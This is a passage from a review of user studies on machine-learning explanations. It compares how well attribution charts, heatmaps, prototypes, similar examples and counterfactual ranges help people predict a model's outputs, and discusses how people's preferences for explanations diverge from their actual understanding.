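- Some picked out the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some guessed from experience which label each feature favoured, then added up the bars.
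- Some looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the values. One student predicted the type of a wine from whether "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than alcohol.

Some students found the charts confusing and ignored them. They went back to focusing on a few features that seemed to matter, as people without any explanation did.

In the main experiment, 335 people each predicted the output of one model, which used five features to classify either people's incomes, types of forest or the quality of wine. After ten practice cases with feedback, people with a chart took one test with the chart in view and another without it. A third group never saw a chart.

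| Share of predictions that were correct | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart in view | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Attribution chart removed | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance chart in view | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Importance chart removed | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never saw a chart | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People who could see the attribution chart did very well, but they could almost read off the answer by comparing red with blue. This was clearest for the forest model, where accuracy fell from 95 to 57 percent when the chart was removed, no better than people managed without ever seeing one. The researchers describe a general trend of people keeping some of the benefit after training with charts. But when they tested each model separately, only one of the six comparisons with the third group was significant, the one for importance charts and wine. Hase and Bansal did find that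 LIME helped people with tabular data.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated how common each strategy was by writing a program to imitate each one and finding which program best matched a person's 18 answers in a test. With the importance chart in view, between 37 and 39 percent of people seemed to add up the bars, which was also the most accurate strategy. Another 22 to 35 percent seemed to ignore the chart. When the attribution chart disappeared, between 32 and 65 percent still tried to add up contributions from memory, and the rest watched a few features instead. Random guessing was the best match for 14 percent of participants. These are rough estimates, because 18 two-option answers can fit more than one strategy and the programs covered only the strategies the students had described.

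Readers also need to know what the features mean. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on a dataset's five most informative features with models trained on the five features that people found easiest to understand from a longer list of informative ones. The researchers turned the models' SHAP values into short written explanations. When people saw the two versions side by side, they chose the one with the more understandable features significantly more often than chance, but the difference wasn't significant when they rated explanations one at a time. Both results concern perceived understanding, and the study didn't test whether people could predict the models' outputs.

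### Where to look and what to look for

The colours of an image heatmap don't add up to an answer in the same way, so readers have to work out the model's rule from what the heatmap highlights. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can do this, using six heatmap methods and 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the earlier images, so the test depended less on memory than Hase and Bansal's forward simulation did. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps that were made without the model and showed the parts of each image that tend to attract attention.

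There were three tasks. In one, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the last, it classified kit foxes and red foxes and often confused them. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the model was wrong on half of the cases for the dogs and the foxes. These are the average scores over the three rounds, for three of the six methods:

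| Share of predictions that were correct | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency map | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, where the model's rule was almost entirely about which part of the image it used. Anyone who notices that the heatmap keeps highlighting snow instead of the animal has learned how the model decides. The gains for leaves were smaller, and only saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. None of the six methods helped with foxes.

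Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what to look for as well as where to look. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the model might be responding to their size, shape or colour, and the heatmap would look the same in each case. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. The more similar the areas were, the less the heatmaps helped. However, the study included only three tasks, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. For example, the fox model's mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 images.

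In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concluded that heatmaps are enough to reveal biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. He then developed CRAFT, a method that extracts visual concepts from a model and estimates each one's importance, so that people can see what the model responds to as well as where in an image.

### How accurate does a heatmap have to be?

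Colin and colleagues also found that the heatmaps with the highest fidelity weren't the most useful, and if anything were slightly less useful than the others. Fidelity may still matter, because the six methods also produced very different pictures, some much more cluttered than others, and this could have hidden its effect.

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only fidelity. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. There was no real AI, and the researchers made each line by generating a random one and adding a peak for class A or a valley for class B, at a random position and covering 15 percent of the line's length. The line already had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap marked its position but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so nobody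 could get the answer from the colours alone.

Each participant saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. In the fully correct version, the heatmap marked the right stretch of the line. In the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped with the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more without it. The heatmaps stayed in view throughout. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

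| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were fully correct. Going from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a drop of .10, or two more mistakes in 20. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive because the data fit anything from a very small improvement to a drop of almost .15.

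Participants were split in a way that the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, almost half of them predicted well, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody got more than 15 predictions right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who could predict the AI's decisions well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

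Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could say that the AI based its decision on a peak or valley in one place. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend of the line. Of all 200 participants, 23 described only the coloured area, not the line underneath. As with the foxes, knowing where to look wasn't enough to work out the rule, even though the rule here was much simpler.

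As the heatmaps became less correct, people's ratings of their own understanding fell more slowly than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55 percent correctness, 37 percent still agreed, although the group's accuracy was close to chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but in most other cases the correlation was close to zero.

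The only error in Baer and colleagues' heatmaps was that they were too far to one side. Real attribution methods may instead spread colour over many irrelevant places or miss part of what matters, and people could find those errors easier or harder to cope with. It is also unclear where current methods would fall on the scale from 55 to 100 percent, because that depends on how researchers measure fidelity.

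## What can people learn from examples and prototypes?

Unlike the fox heatmaps, which showed people only where to look, an example shows a whole case that people can compare with the one they care about. The lender might show applicant A (40 thousand, one missed payment, three years in the job) a similar applicant it also refused, who earned 42 thousand, had missed one payment and had spent two years in the job. A can tell from this that the model treats such applicants alike, but not whether the refusal came from the income, the missed payment or the short time in the job. The main weakness of examples is that they don't show in which respect two cases are similar. A counterfactual example, such as "with no missed payments, you would have scored 26 and got the loan", does single out one feature, but it covers only one change to one case.

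### Finding the most similar cases

To find an applicant's nearest neighbours, a developer needs a way to measure how far apart two records are. The simplest is:

distance = √[(difference in income)² + (difference in missed payments)² + (difference in years)²]

With income in thousands, the refused applicant is √(2² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 away from A. Someone with A's income and time in the job but no missed payments is only 1 away, yet the model approves that person. The formula counts one missed payment the same as one thousand in income, but the model gives it 20 times the weight. If the developer instead measures each difference by the points it adds to or takes off the score, the approved applicant is 10 away and the refused one, still 2.2 away, becomes the nearer neighbour.

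A neural network doesn't have one weight per feature, but each of its layers turns an input into a list of numbers, which is the network's internal representation of that input. Developers can search for training cases with similar lists, often by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of list a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a layer turns applicant A into (3, 4) and three past applicants into (6, 8), (4, 3) and (5, 0). Their cosine similarities to A are 1, 0.96 and 0.6. The first has the maximum similarity of 1, although its numbers are twice as large as A's, because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between the numbers in each list.

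Developers usually look up similar training examples, or neighbours, after the network has made its prediction, so the network may not have relied on anything these examples have in common. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the neighbours to make the prediction. It runs a new image through a trained network, takes the list of numbers from one layer, finds the ten or so training images whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to it, and predicts their most common label. Each neighbour has one vote, so the examples account for the whole prediction. However, the method is a new classifier, and its predictions can differ from the original network's.

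The new classifier was more accurate than the original network on handwritten digits, whichever layer it used in almost every case, but on small photos of animals and vehicles it matched the network only with certain layers. The number of neighbours made much less difference than the choice of layer.

The choice of layer also changes the explanation. For a photo of a blue car, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the late layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite different. Six of the ten cars retrieved from one middle layer were blue. Dong and colleagues concluded that the network relied mainly on the car's shape and less on its colour. The pictures fit that conclusion but can't establish it, since ten photos of cars have many other things in common. The study didn't test what other people would learn from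 the pictures.

### Cases that summarise the data or shaped the model

When developers summarise a whole dataset with prototypes, they can add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. The lender's typical approved applicant has a clean record, and its typical refused one has missed two payments. Someone who saw only these two could easily think that the model never approves people who have missed payments. A useful criticism would be an approved applicant who earns 110 thousand, has missed three payments and has been in the job for four years, for a score of 55 − 30 + 8 = 33. Dong and colleagues point out that prototypes and criticisms don't directly explain any single prediction.

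Another option is to show the training cases that had the most effect on a prediction. For a past borrower z:

influence of z on A = A's score after training on every record − A's score after training on every record except z

Suppose one past borrower missed six payments but still repaid the loan. Without this record, the learning algorithm would have set the weight for missed payments to −11 instead of −10, and A would have scored 15 instead of 16, so the record's influence on A's score is +1. Retraining a large model once per record would take far too long, so developers usually rely on influence functions, which estimate how the weights would shift if one record counted slightly less.

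An influential case doesn't have to resemble the case it influenced. The borrower with six missed payments looks nothing like A, so A might find the example confusing. It is more useful to a developer, who can check whether the record is a mistake.

### Showing which similarities matter

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) illustrates the weakness of examples with films. Someone who likes the same horror films as you is a good guide to horror films, whatever they think of cartoons, so a good example needs to be similar only in the respects that matter. The method sorts a dataset into clusters, chooses one actual case from each as its prototype and marks the features that define the cluster. In a set of recipes, it chose "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype of one cluster and marked beer, chili powder and tomato.

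In a test of the prototypes, 24 people saw the ingredients of recipes without their names and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the questions, they saw the ingredients of a prototype for each cluster. For the other half, they saw the top ingredients from a standard topic model, which describes a cluster by how common each ingredient is in it. Both lists had the same number of ingredients. People assigned 85.9 percent of the recipes correctly with prototypes and 71.3 percent with the topic model's lists. They took about the same time with each. Their ratings showed no significant preference, so they didn't seem to notice they had done better with prototypes.

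The researchers left the marks out of this experiment, so it shows that a real recipe can describe a cluster better than a list of common ingredients. It doesn't show that marking the important features helps. People also know a lot about food, and could probably recognise a chili without any marks. The clusters were groups of similar recipes, not a classifier's decisions, so the study didn't test whether people could predict what a model would do.

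### Networks that compare images with prototypes

Some networks use prototypes to make their predictions. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, learns small patches from its training images that are typical of a class. When it classifies birds, it has ten patches for each of 200 species. For a new photo, it finds the region that best matches each patch, then works out:

score for a species = sum over prototypes of (weight × similarity to the best-matching region)

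It predicts the species with the highest score. The explanation is a set of pairs, each showing a region of the photo and the patch it matched. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree instead. At each branching point, it checks whether the photo contains something similar enough to a patch. Its tree for birds has 511 branching points, with up to ten on a single path.

These networks avoid one problem of post-hoc explanations because they base their predictions on the similarities that the explanation shows. But people can follow the explanation only if they see the similarities too.

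In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this for both networks, using their framework for comparing visual explanations. They also tested two kinds of heatmap, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. They recruited 50 people online for each study and used photos of birds, which most people can't identify by species. They hid the species names, so people had to rely on the explanations.

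In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time in the first task and 25 percent in the second.

The researchers simplified the explanations from both prototype networks after finding in pilot studies that the full versions were too complicated. People using ProtoPNet saw the matched pairs without similarity scores or weights, and rated how similar each pair was. For the distinction task, people using ProtoTree saw the path through the tree up to the last two questions, then answered those themselves to reach one of four species.

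| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people judged correct | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Wrong predictions that people judged correct | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Distinction task: people picked the right species | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% | 45.6% |

The last row includes only photos that the network classified correctly, so the right species was also the model's output. People did about twice as well as guessing with ProtoPNet, but only slightly better than guessing with ProtoTree. Grad-CAM had the highest score, but each explanation had its own interface and participants, so the format isn't the only difference. With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

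People's judgments of what looks similar also differed from the networks'. The correlation between their similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. There was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. The tree structure was probably not the problem, because people correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple practice tree.

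Participants rated their understanding between "fair" and "good" on average, both before and after the task. Their ratings fell slightly when they learned their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

### Criticism of HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised how HIVE asked its questions. They argued that:

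- Fine-grained ratings are unreliable, because people mean different things by the same rating.
- HIVE drew rectangles around the prototypes, which could include parts of the image that the network wasn't using.
- HIVE hid the similarity scores and showed the prototypes of each species separately, although these networks generally compare a photo with all of their prototypes.
- HIVE covered only two prototype networks and one dataset.

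Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and similar animals. They outlined the exact area each network had used. In their first two experiments, people saw two options at a time and could choose either, both or neither. People judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the animal or car in one experiment, and whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing in the other. In the last experiment, people saw the ten prototypes that best matched a photo and guessed which class the network had predicted.

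| | Prototype marks a relevant part | Prototype and region look similar | People guessed the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

The second column supports HIVE's finding about similarity, even though the critics asked a simpler question and drew more accurate outlines. People could usually see what a ProtoTree prototype showed, but they saw the same thing in the matching region only about a third of the time.

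The results in the last column are much better than HIVE's, but they may be weak evidence about the prototypes. The researchers replaced the class names with numbers and printed the number beside each prototype, along with how confident the network was in the match. So people could often find the answer by picking the number that appeared most often, without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's prototypes each belong to several classes, which makes counting harder, and people did much worse with it.

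The researchers also left out every photo for which the network would have changed its prediction if it had used only those ten prototypes. For ProtoPool, this excluded most of the bird photos, because only 12 percent of its predictions for birds stayed the same. People might have found the excluded photos harder, since the explanation would have left out more of what the network used.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that the matches often look wrong because a photo only needs to be closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others to be classified correctly, even if it isn't very similar to any of them. For example, TesNet classified about 88 percent of the mixed animals correctly with only seven prototypes, one per class, but those prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

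This matters for methods that use fewer prototypes to shorten explanations. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use only one prototype for each action of an agent, a program that learns by trial and error. They record the agent's actions in many situations, learn a representative point for each action, and replace it with the nearest recorded situation. They then train a network that chooses actions by comparing new situations with these prototypes. In standard simulated environments, the network performed as well as earlier prototype-based agents whose examples people had to choose by hand. One example per action is easy to read, but the TesNet result shows that good performance doesn't guarantee that people will see how a new situation resembles a prototype.

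Other researchers have tried to make the resemblance clearer. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), Ma and colleagues show several training images for each prototype so that people can see what the images share, and Nauta and colleagues examine why a model treats a prototype and a patch as similar. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 people looked for prototypes that mixed different concepts and sorted the patches of each one into groups. The researchers' method then used these groups to split the prototype in two.

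### Which images make part of a network respond?

Examples can also explain a single unit in an image network, which responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can collect the natural images that produce its strongest responses. They can also make a synthetic image by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's response. Supporters argued that synthetic images isolate the cause of a response. For example, if a unit responds to photos of dogs, a synthetic image might show whether it responds to the eyes or to the whole face.

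Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared natural images with synthetic ones as explanations of what a network unit responds to. Ten people saw images that produced a unit's strongest and weakest responses, then chose which of two new photos would produce a strong response. They were right 92 percent of the time with natural images, 82 percent with synthetic images and close to 50 percent, or chance, when they had no images to learn from. They were also faster and more confident with natural images.

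In a second experiment with 23 people, natural images again worked better, and experts did no better than people without experience of such networks. Accuracy with natural images rose from 73 percent when people saw one image that produced a strong response to 91 percent when they saw nine that produced strong responses and nine that produced weak ones. With several examples, it is easier to see what they have in common, and the images that produce weak responses help rule out features that don't matter.

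But the researchers had made the task as easy as possible by testing people on photos that produced extremely strong or weak responses. Natural examples may also have had an advantage because the test photos were natural too, although the researchers replied that networks mostly process natural images.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understood what caused a response. People saw two copies of a photo, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would still produce the stronger response. With 50 people in each group, accuracy was 68 percent with synthetic images, 66 to 67 percent with natural images and other alternatives, and 60 percent with no examples. Natural images therefore lost their advantage over synthetic ones, and neither kind helped much.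 Examples leave open which part of a photo matters, and this task comes closer to testing whether people know.

Fel ran the same kind of test on 174 people, using MACO, a newer way of making synthetic images. He found that the type of visualisation significantly affected whether people chose correctly. He tested units in the output layer, whereas Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested units in earlier layers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with his.

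In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original task on a much larger scale, with nine networks and more than 1,900 people. They found that natural images still worked better than synthetic ones, with accuracy of about 80 percent. Larger and newer networks were no easier to understand, and some were harder.

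The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photos with photos from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, which are still very strong. Accuracy fell sharply with natural images and was close to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers found no sign that the new photos belonged to a separate group that the unit responds to for a different reason. People had learned to recognise the images that a unit responds to most, but they were much worse at predicting its response to other images.

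### Counterfactual examples

To make a counterfactual example for applicant A, a developer searches for the changed record x′ that solves this problem:

make distance(A, x′) as small as possible, while the model approves x′

A clean record, an income of 48 thousand or five years in the job would each get A the loan. The simple distance formula ranks the clean record first because it is 1 away, compared with 2 for the extra years and 8 for the extra income. But A can't undo a missed payment, so one of the other examples would probably be more useful.

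Counterfactual examples avoid the problem that applicant D had with feature attributions, because a counterfactual would show directly that D would get the loan with a clean record.

However, one example gives only one point at which the decision changes. An applicant who reads "you would have got the loan with an income of 48 thousand" may still wonder about 46 or 60 thousand. Several examples can help. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that Bove and colleagues found that people understood a loan model better, and felt that they did, when they saw several counterfactual examples instead of one.

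VanNostrand and colleagues tested another solution, giving a range for every feature. The model approves any application that falls within all the ranges. They trained a model on real loan data with four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and its length. They then showed 252 people with no special expertise a series of refused applications with counterfactual explanations. About half saw single points and the rest saw ranges, in the form of numbers, sentences or number lines.

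Each person answered 12 questions. Four asked which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved, and four asked whether the model would approve a new application. The last four described an approved application and asked which feature would be most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

| Average score | Single points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
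| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Ranges were significantly better on all three measures, and people did better with them on each type of question. Presenting the information as numbers, sentences or number lines made no significant difference to how many answers were correct, but people took about six minutes with number lines and eight with sentences. People who rated their own understanding higher tended to give more correct answers.

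Participants' comments suggest why ranges helped. Of the 125 people shown single points, 45 said they had judged applications by their closeness to the example. This is unreliable, because the model may refuse an application very near the example and approve one much further away. Of the 127 people shown ranges, 59 said they had checked whether an application's values fell inside the ranges.

The test also favoured ranges. The explanation stayed in view, and the researchers wrote the answer options by changing an application to fit the explanation and then adjusting some of its values, so people with ranges could often read off the answer, much as people with red and blue attribution bars could. The study shows that ranges are easier to use for the application they explain, but not that people learned how the model would treat a different applicant. It also had no group without explanations,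 so it can't show how much the single points helped, if at all.

Many participants understood what they would have to change but not why. Of the 252 people, 69 said the values in the explanations confused them. Some explanations recommended asking for a larger loan, and a few participants suspected that the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy". VanNostrand and colleagues point out that such advice can have a sensible reason, since a bank might refuse a loan too small to be profitable, but the counterfactual explanations didn't include reasons.

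## Do the explanations people prefer help them predict the model?

Asking people which explanation they like best is quick and cheap, but their answers may reveal little about what they understood. In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who rated their own understanding higher tended to give more correct answers. In the recipe test by Kim, Rudin and Shah, people did much better with prototypes but didn't prefer them. Of two larger experiments from 2020, one collected thousands of choices between attributions and examples, and the other tested whether similar explanations helped people predict a model's output.

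### Which explanations do people choose?

For *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each question showed an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They ran separate studies for photos of everyday objects such as ships and aeroplanes, tweets with a positive or negative tone, recordings of spoken keywords, and heart signals. They collected 4,970 choices after removing people who answered too fast or failed too many check questions.

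The study covered six methods. Four were attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and Grad-CAM++, a newer version of Grad-CAM with more compact heatmaps. The fifth, Anchor, gives a rule that is enough to make the prediction very likely, such as the presence of a certain word in a tweet. The sixth shows the training examples most similar to the input, by cosine similarity in a late layer of the network. The researchers wrote their own software for this last method because they found none readily available.

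| How often people chose each method when it was offered | Photos | Text | Audio | Heart signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Saliency map | 39.4% | Not tested | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | Not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |

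People chose between two methods at a time, so a method they liked about as much as the others would score 50 percent. Examples scored far higher for photos, audio and heart signals. For text, people preferred LIME, and they also chose SHAP more often than examples. The margins of error were about 3 to 5 points, so chance can't explain the large differences.

Jeyakumar and colleagues think examples did well when they closely resembled the input. For a photo, the nearest training images often showed the same kind of object at a similar size and position. For a tweet, the examples could seem unrelated to the input. Those given for a tweet about cooking with a stepfather were about jogging, shopping and a glee club party. LIME instead coloured the tweet's words by sentiment, usually in a way that matched people's intuitions.

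An explanation that matches people's intuitions may not describe the model accurately. If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky behind them, an accurate heatmap highlights the sky, but the researchers point out that people might prefer to see the aeroplane highlighted. Someone would need to know about the sky to predict the network's mistakes, just as people predicted the husky and wolf model better once Grad-CAM had shown them the snow. Three photos of other aeroplanes wouldn't conflict with people's intuitions in this way, because they don't show what the network relied on.

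The participants knew the model's prediction in every question and never had to predict anything, so the study measured only preference. It also included no global explanations and no tabular data. The researchers caution that their results show which methods appeal to people without machine learning knowledge, but don't show that any method is "inherently superior".

Later papers don't always keep this distinction. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that developers should use more prototypes to explain models of tabular data. They cite the study as evidence of a "consistent human preference for and better comprehension of" examples across images, text and audio, although the study didn't test comprehension and its participants preferred LIME for text. They do acknowledge that the supposed cognitive benefits of prototypes remain largely unproven in practice,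 and they call for tests of task performance instead of satisfaction surveys.

### Testing prediction before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One task was to predict how a model would classify people's incomes, and the other was to predict whether a model would call a sentence from a film review positive or negative. For each test, a student worked with one dataset and one kind of explanation:

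- LIME listed five features with their weights and the predicted probability.
- Anchor gave a rule.
- The "decision boundary" method showed a counterfactual example and the edits that led to it, one at a time.
- The prototype method showed the most similar prototype and up to six feature scores.
- A composite explanation combined all four.

The forward simulation test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 cases with their true labels and the model's outputs.
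2. Without looking back, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw a case, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. They later repeated the task, this time also seeing an explanation of the original output.

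The forward test used cases that were new to the students, and the model was wrong on half of them, so neither the explanations nor the true labels revealed the answers. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's output half the time, so someone who always answered "no change" would score 50 percent.

The researchers collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests, with ten students taking a second test. Before seeing any explanations, students predicted about 63 percent of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71 percent for incomes. The table shows the change in their accuracy afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of simulation, and the last two combine both datasets.

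| Change in accuracy | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain for incomes (p = .014) and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual simulation (p = .032) were statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Combining all four methods produced no clear gain in any column.

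Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the case in question. In the counterfactual test, students had the explanation in front of them, while in the forward test they had to remember it.

In one question, the model classified the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words, but the output stayed positive. With LIME or prototypes, five of six responses were correct, up from three before the explanations. LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" contributed strongly to the positive classification, and the edited version kept both words. The prototype was another lukewarm review with a "but" in the middle.

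The explanations were less useful for the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Changing three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", switched the model's output to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave all three changed words tiny weights, so students had no reason to expect the switch. The prototype was a review of another film and didn't show which similarities mattered.

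### How much can 39 tests show?

The design was careful, but the study was small, with only three or four students in most of the ten combinations of dataset and explanation. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 2 to 20 points for LIME's gain on the income data and from about 1 to 18 for the gain from prototypes in counterfactual simulation, so either gain could be large or almost too small to matter.

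The other results are just as uncertain, so they don't show that the explanations failed. For film reviews, the composite explanation's effect on accuracy could have been anywhere from a 7-point drop to a 15-point gain.

The table also contains 20 comparisons, so about one would be expected to fall below p = .05 by chance even if no explanation had any effect. A common correction divides .05 by the number of comparisons, and neither gain meets the resulting threshold of .0025. That threshold is too strict because the two halves of the table use the same responses, but neither gain meets the threshold for ten comparisons (.005) either. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals, and the number of comparisons is another reason for caution.

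The study also doesn't show that attributions beat examples on tabular data. LIME's gain for incomes was about 10 points larger than the prototypes' gain, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 13 points, which I estimated from the two intervals. The difference could therefore easily be chance, even if only one of the two gains is significant.

The study also had no control group that repeated the tests without explanations. Students saw the same cases twice, so they might have improved a little through practice. Most of the changes were small, which suggests that practice didn't help much, but a control group would have settled the question.

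The prototype method also differs from the others in a more basic way. LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method explained an ordinary neural network, while the prototype method was a network of its own, which scored each class like this:

score for a class = the highest value of e^(−distance²) among the prototypes of that class

The distance is between the network's internal representation of the input and a prototype. The value is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. This network was about as accurate as the ordinary one (81.9 against 83.5 percent for incomes), but two models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. So students who saw prototypes were predicting a different model from students who saw LIME, and that model may have been easier or harder to predict.

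The prototype explanations also included feature scores, which showed how much each feature contributed to the match. These scores partly make up for the main weakness of examples. But they may have helped just as much as the examples did, so the gain can't be credited to the examples alone.

Other experiments also gave conflicting results about what helps. According to a survey by Rong and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that feature importance and counterfactual examples both improved people's demonstrated understanding. In another study in the survey, neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations did better than showing people example images of each class.

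### Did students predict better with explanations they liked?

Students gave LIME the highest average rating for both datasets, 5.36 out of 7 for incomes and 4.78 for film reviews. The composite explanation came second for both, although it raised accuracy for incomes by only 0.33 points.

The two 2020 experiments overlap most closely on text: both included models that classified short texts as positive or negative, and participants in both preferred LIME. But LIME raised the accuracy of students' predictions for film reviews by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The texts and participants differed, so this isn't a direct test, but it doesn't suggest that LIME's popularity for text reflects a large gain in understanding.

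Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students did better on the questions where they rated the explanation more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. A useful relationship is still possible, because a gain of five points for each step would be large over a seven-point scale. Ratings didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect model predictions, so students don't seem to have simply rated explanations higher when the model was right.

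*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked 698 people why they preferred certain explanations, and found that some favoured those they could easily accept given what they already knew or believed. An applicant who thinks lenders should care mostly about income may like any explanation that mentions income first, even if the model relies more on other factors.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants compared explanations of what an AI agent would do next. In interviews, some acknowledged that certain explanations didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked those explanations at least as much as the alternatives. They reasoned that the explanations could be valid for an agent with a different strategy.

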